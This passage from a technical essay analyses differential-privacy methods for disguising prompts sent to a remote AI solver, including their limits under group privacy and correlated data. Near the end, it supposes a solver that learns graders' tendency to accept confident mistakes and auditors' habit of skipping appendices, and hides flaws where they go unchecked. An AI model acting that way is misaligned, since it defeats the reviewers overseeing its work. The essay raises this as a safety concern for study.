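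Now add up this inequality over every pair of different problems. Let P be the average probability that she gets the right solution. Each p(i|i) appears N − 1 times on the left, so the left side comes to (N − 1)NP. The right side is e^ε times the total probability of wrong solutions, which is at most N(1 − P). Therefore (N − 1)P ≤ e^ε(1 − P), or

P ≤ e^ε/(e^ε + N − 1).

Randomised response reaches this limit exactly if the device sends the true problem with that probability and otherwise sends one of the others at random. The figures below were calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments.

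| Number of problems | Right problem at ε = 1 | At ε = 5 | At ε = 10 | ε for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.027% | 1.5% | 69% | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00027% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 13.8 |

With a million possible problems and ε = 1, the right problem reaches the solver about three times in a million. Twenty yes-or-no details are enough to tell a million problems apart, so this is a small set. At ε = 13.8 the right problem reaches the solver half the time, but an adversary's odds on which problem is the right one can then change by a factor of about a million.

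A long series of messages leaves even less for each one. If 1,000 messages share a total budget of 1, each has an ε of only 0.0058. A yes-or-no answer is then truthful with probability 0.5015, and the device's choice among a million problems is almost random.

The limit depends on two assumptions that a designer can try to avoid. The first is that the problems need different solutions, since problems that share a solution count only once toward N. The second is that the solver returns only one solution. If it returns m solutions and the asker keeps the one she needs, the same proof gives a limit m times as high, up to a probability of 1.

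### Replacing words with similar ones

Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, met this obstacle with single words. Under ordinary local privacy, any word must have a real chance of turning into any other, however unrelated. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and ε = 1, the right word would survive about once in 18,000 attempts. They therefore used a looser definition, distance-based privacy, which requires that

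Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = y],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs. The idea came from location privacy, where a phone may report a place near its owner but hardly ever one on another continent. For text, the distance comes from a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words with related meanings lie close together. The method treats each word separately.

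1. The program looks up the word's list of numbers.
2. It adds random noise, with larger shifts less likely. A smaller ε means more noise.
3. It sends the word whose numbers are closest to the result.

Suppose "flu" is at distance 1 from "cold" and distance 8 from "mortgage". At ε = 1, the output can change an adversary's odds between "flu" and "cold" by a factor of at most 2.7, and between "flu" and "mortgage" by a factor of at most 2,981. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a general framework in which the distance between two sentences of equal length is usually the sum of the distances between their words. If two ten-word sentences differ by a distance of 3 at each word, the maximum factor at ε = 1 is therefore e^30.

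*Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) points out that the ε in this definition matches the standard one only if any two different inputs are at distance 1. With any other distance, the same ε can mean strong or weak protection. Feyisetan and colleagues state that they do not claim a guarantee in the traditional sense.

They report a loss of less than 2 per cent when they trained classifiers on the altered words to sort text into two classes. That task draws on many people's words and needs only the words' general meaning. Their guarantee also covers only one word per user, not what someone could learn from a user's words together.

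Altered words matter more when a solver has to answer a single request. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) includes a restaurant review before and after word replacement at ε = 8. The price of a cocktail changes from $8 to $9, its normal price changes from $12 to $14, and the tuna appetizer becomes a tuna dessert. A classifier could probably still tell that the customer enjoyed the meal, but a solver asked to check the bill would get it wrong.

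### Private paraphrasing

Utpala and colleagues proposed DP-Prompt, which rewrites the whole document instead.

1. The program asks a language model to paraphrase the document.
2. For the next token, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score. The program clips the scores to a range from b₁ to b₂.
3. It divides the scores by a number T, called the temperature, and picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/T).
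4. It adds the token to the paraphrase and repeats the process until it has n tokens.

The third step is the exponential mechanism. Each token has an ε of twice the range of the scores divided by T, a formula that *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) also gives, so the whole paraphrase has

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

The protected unit is the document, so the guarantee covers any two documents, however different. But ε grows with the length of the paraphrase. If the token scores span 10 points and the sampling temperature T is 1.5, a 100-token paraphrase has an ε of about 1,333. Lowering ε to 1 would require a T of 2,000, but the paraphrase would then be gibberish because the best token would be only 0.5 per cent more likely than the worst.

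Utpala and colleagues therefore judged privacy by attacks rather than by ε. They had ChatGPT paraphrase film and restaurant reviews, with ten possible authors in each set. A program that classified the reviews as positive or negative did as well as before. An attacker trained only on original film reviews became 54 per cent worse at identifying the author, but one trained on paraphrases became only 10 per cent worse and still scored about 0.89 out of 1.

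The paraphrase of the restaurant review also kept the $8 cocktail, the $3.25 club soda and the lack of phone reception. Paraphrasing defends against someone who recognises a writing style. If Costa asked what mortgage a salary of 58,000 would support, a good paraphrase would still contain the 58,000.

Utpala and colleagues concede that uploading a document to ChatGPT for paraphrasing defeats the purpose of local privacy, and they also tested smaller models that people can run themselves. Their theorem covers one document and assumes that the model was not trained on documents of the same kind.

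### Scrambling characters

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, add the noise to individual characters. The user's device keeps each character with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 93) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. This is the N-problem limit with N = 94. Spaces stay in place. The solver, a remote model, then corrects the text as well as it can before carrying out the task.

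The method relies on common words being easier to repair than names and numbers. For example, a reader can correct a garbled "Please call a doctor", but "Ch%r$y" could be Cherry, Sherry or Chervy. Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-4o mini repair 1,304 medical records, in which names, places, phone numbers and record numbers counted as sensitive.

| ε per character | Characters unchanged | Sensitive words recovered | Other words recovered |
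|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 61% | 6.0% | 42.9% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 81% | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 92% | 74.1% | 92.5% |

They recommend ε = 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the repaired records were about 80 per cent similar to summaries of the originals. Sensitive words were recovered at close to the rate expected by chance for words made of random characters. A second round of repairs raised that rate only from 17.9 to 19.3 per cent.

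These results are better than the formal guarantee suggests. The guarantee applies to each character, so a six-letter word has a total ε of 33, which lets an adversary's odds change by a factor of about 200 trillion. In practice, a name stays hidden because the surrounding text does not help the solver guess it. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a patient list or staff directory could narrow down the possibilities.

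"Maternity" and "diabetes" are common words, so the solver would usually restore them. The method would therefore tend to hide Costa's name and reveal why she was writing. But at ε = 5.5, any particular wrong character appears in a given position only 0.3 per cent of the time. If she signed ten messages, the solver could almost certainly recover her name too by taking the most common character in each position.

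### Noise inside the model

Gu and colleagues' system randomises the numbers for each token and relies heavily on extra inputs that help the server's model cope with the noise. In one test, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step, was 2,739 without the extra inputs and 17 with them.

That test used μ = 52 per token. The lowest μ in these tests was 20, which raised the perplexity to 196 with the same number of values per token. Even at μ = 20, the guarantee allows an adversary to tell two very different tokens apart almost every time.

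Gu and colleagues also set the noise according to how many tokens an attacker could recover, and scored how closely the generated text matched the real continuation in meaning. With Llama 3 and Wikipedia text, the score was 0.77 without protection, 0.72 when the attacker recovered 10 per cent of tokens, and 0.56 at 2 per cent. A better attack might recover more tokens at the same noise level.

Their tests also raise doubts about InferDPT. It scored 0.74 whether the attacker recovered 2 or 20 per cent of tokens. The small model on the user's device scored 0.77 without the server, so it may have answered the true prompt itself without using the garbled reply.

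| Method | Protected unit | Treatment of several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | A word, with less protection against distant alternatives | Outside the guarantee |
| DP-Prompt | A document | The theorem covers one document |
| Character noise | A character | The total covers one word |
| Noisy representations | A token | The theorem covers one token |

### Does differential privacy suit prompts?

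Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that differential privacy suits prompts badly. A database curator can protect one person's record, but language has no natural unit of this kind. Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that it ruins the answer, while if only single words are protected, the rest of the prompt can give the secret away. Measuring similarity by the distance between embeddings adds a further difficulty, because two texts can be close by that measure and still differ in a detail that identifies someone.

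Ganesh and colleagues also point out that the guarantee does not hide what all the alternatives have in common. In their example, the mechanism replaces a medicine's name with that of a similar one, so an adversary cannot be sure which medicine the user takes but can still guess the illness.

A defender of differential privacy could reply that this example counts against distance-based privacy in particular. Under ordinary local privacy with a small ε, the replacement is almost equally likely to be any medicine on the list, so it reveals little about the illness. However, the solver then almost never receives the right name. Ganesh and colleagues are therefore largely right about prompts rewritten in full, because a strict definition removes information the solver needs, and loosening it enough to keep that information lets related words reveal the secret.

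They also looked for privacy tools that people can use with chatbots, starting from a public list and then searching the web. They found 11, and none used differential privacy. Nearly half ran a language model on the user's own machine, and the others masked personal details or used secure hardware. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that ease of use strongly influences what people adopt. The sample is small, and a tool's popularity is not evidence that it protects people. Masking software has no formal guarantee and can miss an identifier in an unfamiliar format, such as Batan Arachchige and colleagues' example "j.holmes ext 74219", whereas adding noise to every character does not depend on recognising identifiers.

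Ganesh and colleagues argue that an imperfect general tool may not be better than none, because it may give users false confidence and lead them to share more. They recommend separate tools for separate uses, which still allows differential privacy where a designer can say exactly what is secret.

### Changing only the personal part

*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) disguises some of the stored facts about the user that an assistant adds to each request. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The device sends the request and the shared facts to the solver unchanged. For each withheld fact, it sends a category from a fixed public list, such as a broad group of occupations.

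1. The device divides the total ε equally among the withheld facts that have a suitable list, and blanks out the rest.
2. It scores each category from 0 to 1 for similarity to the true fact.
3. It picks a category with the exponential mechanism, using that fact's part of the budget.

The protected unit is the full set of withheld facts in the profile. Suppose the total ε is 2 and there are two withheld facts, one of which is an occupation with ten possible categories. If the right category scores 1 and the others score 0, the device picks the right one about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice.

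A more elaborate version, DP-BLOCK, also generalises or hides shared facts that would reveal a withheld one. In one example, the user shares the occupation "cultural project manager" but withholds a history of internships in cultural projects, so DP-BLOCK sends only "managers". The formal guarantee does not cover this extra precaution.

Li and colleagues tested 500 profiles with budgets from 2 to 8,192. DP-BLOCK kept 89 per cent of the shared facts and disclosed at most 35 per cent of the withheld ones. Methods that rewrite the whole profile kept at most 18 per cent of the shared facts when they disclosed no more than DP-BLOCK. An attacker could still recover many withheld facts from the request and the shared facts, which the guarantee treats as public.

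In a smaller test, a judge model rated the answers about as good as those based on the true profile. But the categories were often wrong. In a published example with a budget of 64, the internships became "clerical support workers". The tasks may therefore have depended little on the withheld facts. If so, deleting those facts would have been safer and might have worked nearly as well.

Profile-DP accounts for many messages. The device can reuse one randomised profile in any number of requests without using more of the budget. If it generates fresh profiles, their ε values add up. DP-BLOCK may make different choices for different requests, so its profiles are not automatically reusable.

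### Sending decoys

An asker can also avoid the N-problem limit by asking for several solutions. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt such as "What are the recommended restaurants in Britain?" into a general instruction and a private attribute, "Britain". An intermediary sees the instruction but only an encrypted version of the attribute, and it adds decoy questions about other countries. The solver answers them all, and the user keeps the answer about Britain. To reduce the expense, the intermediary groups users with the same instruction so they share the decoys.

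On business questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.82 out of 1 with this protection at ε = 1 and 0.85 without it. DP-Prompt scored 0.50, and RanText, which replaces tokens, scored 0.38. Both of those methods protect the whole text, so the comparison favours SharedRequest. When Mai and colleagues restricted a token-replacement method to the same private attributes, it scored 0.69.

The decoys have to be plausible. When the system chose them at random, a classifier scored around 80 per cent at picking out the genuine prompts. After the system removed unlikely combinations, the score fell to 63 per cent or less. The set must also look the same whichever prompt is genuine. If a user asked about Britain every week with fresh decoys, and the solver could link the requests, Britain might soon be the only country to appear every time. The intermediary keeps users anonymous to prevent such links, but the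 basic version fails if the intermediary colludes with the solver. Mai and colleagues give a composition rule for their relaxed guarantee, which covers only the attributes that users mark as private.

### Which problems tolerate a disguise?

The simplest case is a problem whose private facts are only numbers in a known formula. Costa can ask how lenders calculate the largest mortgage they will offer and then enter her salary on her own device. One formula covers every salary, so the N-problem limit doesn't apply and the solver learns nothing about Costa's. An engineer can do the same with a standard formula for the load on a beam. The question still reveals an interest in mortgages or beams.

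Other problems have a standard form that leaves out the story behind them. Costa's device could turn the duty rota into a list of constraints on workers 1 to 4, shuffling which worker gets which number. The solver could not then tell apart firms with the same constraints, because they would all send the same kind of message. But it would still receive the exact constraints, including the number of workers. The device cannot guarantee any finite ε between problems with different standard forms unless it also randomises which form it sends.

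A private choice from a public list works if the list is short or if near misses are useful. With four options and ε = 3, the device can send the best one 87 per cent of the time. With 1,000 options, that falls to 2 per cent, but if 50 of them would be suitable, the device can send one of those 51 per cent of the time. Near misses may be useful for exercise plans and reading lists, but usually not for proofs, because changing one symbol can make a true statement false.

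The hardest cases are problems made up almost entirely of private details. A letter to an estranged brother has no useful standard form, and a bug in a company's program may depend on the lines of code the company wants to hide.

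## What could the solver still learn within the budget?

Even if Costa's device randomises every message and never exceeds its budget, the solver can still learn things that affect her. Differential privacy limits only the difference her data makes, so it does not restrict conclusions the solver would reach from other people's data alone.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. Suppose an insurer used to put everyone's risk of the disease at 2 per cent, and the study shows that the risk for smokers is 10 per cent. The insurer then raises the premium of a smoker called Alice, which she could not have prevented by staying out of the study.

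### Dalenius's ideal

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard in 1977, which the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) reprints. Under his definition, a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without the statistics. This applies even if the person was not in the survey or the survey did not ask about the fact. By this standard, the smoking study discloses something about every smoker.

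Most useful tables also disclose something about individuals. In one of the report's examples, 230 of the 260 people who receive a benefit in one county have a monthly income above $2,000. Anyone who knows that a neighbour receives the benefit can infer, with 88 per cent confidence, that her income is above that level. The committee adopted Dalenius's definition but warned that requiring zero risk would end a large proportion of all releases.

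*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful release can meet the ideal against every adversary. Its example is a table of women's average heights by nationality. Suppose an adversary has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells him little until he sees the table, from which he can work out her exact height, even if nobody measured her for it.

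The proof turns this into a general method that uses a form of encryption called a one-time pad. A simplified version with one secret bit has three steps.

1. A useful release must contain something the adversary could not have predicted. Suppose it shows whether the men or the women at a large firm took more sick leave, and he had thought either equally likely. Let r be 1 if the women took more and 0 otherwise.
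2. Someone who knows the firm's data also knows whether Costa is pregnant. Let y be 1 if she is and 0 if not. This person tells the adversary only whether y and r are the same.
3. Without the release, the hint is worthless, because r is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With the release, the adversary knows r and can work out y.

Noise does not prevent this if the release is still accurate enough to be useful. Two noisy releases may differ slightly, so the full proof uses error correction to recover the same pad from either one. Real answers are also not perfectly random, so to hide an ℓ-bit secret, the simpler of Dwork and Naor's two proofs extracts ℓ nearly random bits from answers with somewhat more than 3ℓ bits of uncertainty.

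Dwork and Naor concede that an adversary with exactly the right hint is arguably contrived, but they argue that a database's usefulness is what keeps it from meeting Dalenius's standard. Encryption can meet a similar standard because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. With a statistical database, the analyst is both the recipient and the possible eavesdropper. Dwork had already drawn the practical conclusion in *Differential Privacy* in 2006, which was to measure only the risk a person adds by taking part.

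### The same conclusion with or without Alice

Kasiviswanathan and Smith express this relative promise in terms of an adversary's beliefs. They compare what he concludes from the real release with what he would have concluded from the same output if the curator had replaced Alice's record with a default value. Under ε-differential privacy, the probability he assigns to any claim differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The exponent has a 2 because the output's probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, and each can change by a factor of up to e^ε.

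At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.22. If the insurer would have estimated Alice's risk at 10 per cent without her record, its estimate with her record can be at most 12.2 per cent. The comparison excludes the earlier rise from 2 to 10 per cent, because that rise happens with or without her record. The limit holds whatever the insurer believed beforehand, even if it believed that Alice's record was closely related to other people's.

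If the mechanism has a failure allowance δ, the promise may fail with probability up to 4√(nδ) for a database of n people. With 10,000 people, this limit is 40 per cent at δ = 10⁻⁶ but only 0.4 per cent at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This is a stronger reason to choose a very small δ than the usual advice to keep it well below 1/n.

### What many askers have in common

Suppose 10,000 people grade a solver's proofs, and each reports by randomised response, at ε = 1, whether they would accept a faulty proof if it were written confidently. The solver can estimate the share who would accept it to within about one percentage point, while learning little about any one grader.

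Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about this kind of knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they compare a system that models its inspectors to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Her marks go up, but they become weaker evidence that she knows the subject. A solver that knows how often graders accept confident mistakes has a similar advantage, and it can learn this without exceeding any grader's privacy budget.

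The solver can also learn general psychology and shared tastes in the same way. To hide a fact that many people share, a designer has to protect them as a group. By the group privacy rule, 20 askers with ε = 1 each have a combined bound of ε = 20, which lets an adversary's odds change by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

The table below shows how quickly protection disappears. In it, either everyone in the group has some characteristic or nobody does, and the solver initially thinks both equally likely. In the last column, a trusted intermediary sends the solver one count with Laplace noise at ε = 1, and the solver guesses "everyone" if the count is above half the group's size and "nobody" otherwise.

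| People who share the fact | Bound on ε for the group | Highest confidence the bound allows | Correct guesses from one noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 20 | Over 99.9999% | 99.998% |

Local noise helps only slightly. If each of the 20 people sends a randomised response at ε = 1 instead, the majority answer is right about 98.5 per cent of the time.

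Each of the 20 would need an ε of 0.05 to bring the group's bound down to 1, and the majority answer would be right about 54 per cent of the time. With 10,000 graders, each would need an ε of 0.0001, and the typical error in the survey would be about a million people, a hundred times the number who took part. Dwork and Naor expected privacy bounds to "disintegrate with increasing group size", because the purpose of a statistical database is to release facts about large groups. If a solver must not learn what graders tend to approve of, its developers have to withhold the grades, because no amount of noise will hide the graders' habits and still let the solver learn from them.

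### A limit in bits

A budget limits the total information the solver receives from all its askers. Let X be the private data of n people and Y everything the solver receives about them, with a guarantee of ε for each person. Sarwate and colleagues treat a mechanism as a channel from X to Y and point out that the average privacy loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The limit follows from this fact and group privacy.

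Any two versions of X differ in the data of at most n people, so no output can be more than e^(nε) times as likely under one as under the other. It also cannot be more than e^(nε) times as likely under the real X as it is on average over all possible versions. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average logarithm of this last ratio, so

I(X; Y) ≤ nε nats, or about 1.44nε bits.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The limit applies only to the strict definition, since a nonzero δ allows rare outputs with unlimited privacy loss. The limit also covers anything the solver learns about human psychology from these people, because that knowledge has to come through their data.

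For 20 askers at ε = 1, the limit is 29 bits, and for 10,000 it is about 14,400. A yes-or-no fact about graders in general takes at most one bit, so the larger limit leaves room for thousands of such facts. Actual mechanisms usually convey less than the limit. A randomised response at ε = 1 carries at most 0.16 bits, so 10,000 of them carry at most about 1,600, which still leaves room for many such facts.

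Capping mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant use to describe the independence of an audit, would not guarantee a low ε. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give a counterexample in which a curator publishes one randomly chosen person's record. If 1,000 people have one secret bit each, the output shares only a thousandth of a bit on average with any one person's record, but it always exposes somebody.

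### Colleagues on one project

In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved that a mechanism cannot be both useful and private without assumptions about how the data arise, a result they called a "no free lunch" theorem. If the output reliably separates even a few possible databases, the data could be related in a way that makes an adversary almost certain of a sensitive fact they could previously only guess.

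The people who bring problems to a solver can easily be related in this way. Suppose Costa is one of 20 engineers who maintain a bridge, and the owner has not announced whether it has cracks. All 20 will ask the solver about repairs if it does, and none will otherwise. An intermediary sends the solver a noisy count of these questions at ε = 1. This case matches the last row of the table above, so the solver can tell almost every time whether the bridge has cracks, and therefore what Costa is working on. Even if Costa never used the solver, it could infer this nearly as well from the other 19 engineers' questions.

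Real colleagues are less uniform, but this adds little protection. Suppose each engineer's true answer matches the state of the bridge only four times out of five, and the solver receives it through randomised response at ε = 1. The majority of the 20 responses is still right about 89 per cent of the time. Colleagues on a project work from the same drawings to the same standard and deadline, and one engineer's result is often the starting point for another's question. The records of strangers in a health survey are usually related only through general patterns, such as the effect of smoking.

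Defenders of differential privacy reply that an inference from correlated data is not a loss caused by taking part. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's comparison supports this, because the adversary would have reached nearly the same conclusion without Costa's record. In their survey of attacks, Dwork and colleagues go further and do not count detecting a correlation as an attack, since statistical analysis is meant to find such correlations.

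This reply is convincing for the smoking study, because other people benefit from the result and Alice's absence would not have changed it. It is much less convincing for the firm that employs the engineers, because the firm decides for all 20 whether to use the solver. If none of them had sent anything, the solver would not have learned about the cracks from their messages. The firm should therefore treat the whole project as the protected unit. With a total ε of 1, each engineer would have 0.05 for all their messages together, which is too little for most technical problems.

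Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework, published in 2012, offers a more flexible way to handle correlation. The designer specifies which secrets to protect, which pairs of secrets an adversary must not be able to tell apart, and which probability distributions θ might describe the data. For every such pair s and s′, every distribution θ in which both are possible, and every output y, the mechanism must satisfy

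Pr[M(X) = y | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = y | s′, θ].

If the secrets are individual records and the designer allows only distributions in which people's records are independent, this is ordinary differential privacy. For the bridge, the pair would be "cracked" and "sound", and θ would describe how likely each engineer is to ask about repairs in either case. If the engineers' answers independently match the state of the bridge four times out of five, the total ε of the 20 randomised responses falls from 20 to about 11.4, which is still far too high to keep the secret.

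The designer has to choose θ correctly, and a firm may not know how closely related its engineers' successive questions will be. Pufferfish guarantees also do not always combine by simple addition, so a ledger may not be able to track them over many messages. *Relations among different privacy notions* (2019) instead extends Kasiviswanathan and Smith's comparison to correlated records, but its definition also requires a description of how the records are related.

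### What the solver knew before the first message

A ledger starts at zero when an asker sends her first message, but the solver already has a good deal of information about people from its training, which may include text about Costa. No later budget can remove this information or count it toward the total.

The solver's final confidence also depends on what it knew beforehand, because ε limits only the change in the odds. If training had already made the solver 90 per cent confident of a claim about Costa, a budget of ε = 1 would let it reach 96 per cent. The same factor of e limits a later model that rereads her stored messages, but that model may start from better-informed odds. The budget therefore sets no fixed upper limit on the solver's final confidence.

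Training can supply the hints in Dwork and Naor's proof. Suppose the solver's training data includes an old interview mentioning that Costa always works the same hours as the rest of her team. The remark reveals little by itself, but if the team's protected messages later show that most of them work nights, the solver can infer that Costa does too. Few human analysts would have read the interview, but a model trained on much of the web might have.

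Beliefs acquired in training may also be wrong, which causes trouble for mechanisms with a δ. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe an example by Dwork and McSherry, retold here with sick leave. An adversary is sure that nobody in a firm of 10,000 took leave, except possibly Costa. In fact everybody did, and the curator publishes the count with Gaussian noise. The published count is close to 10,000, which is extremely unlikely whether the adversary assumes one person took leave or none. But it is slightly closer to one than to zero, and this far into the tail of a Gaussian, that small difference changes the odds enormously. He becomes practically certain that Costa took leave. If the curator had used Laplace noise at ε = 1, his odds could have changed by a factor of at most e. A solver with mistaken beliefs about its askers could become just as certain of other conclusions about them, some of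 them false.

### What a budget still protects

The budget still protects anything that depends on one asker alone, such as Costa's question about maternity pay, an unusual phrase that would identify her, or a mistake that only she makes. The solver cannot reliably detect such details in a noisy count at ε = 1, however many other people contribute.

This has some value for safety as well as privacy. Suppose one auditor never reads the appendices of a design, though all her colleagues do. If everything the solver receives about her work has a total ε of 1, and it starts with even odds, it can become at most 73 per cent confident that she skips them. That makes it riskier for the solver to hide a flaw there. The protection is weaker when a small team shares a habit. If all three auditors of a design skip the appendices, the bound for the three together is 3, and the solver can become up to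 95 per cent confident that they do.

In a large pool, the solver can exploit auditors' common habits without knowing about any particular auditor. If reports from 10,000 auditors show that half skip the appendices, a flaw hidden there has a 50% chance of getting past the next auditor, even if she has never sent the solver a message.
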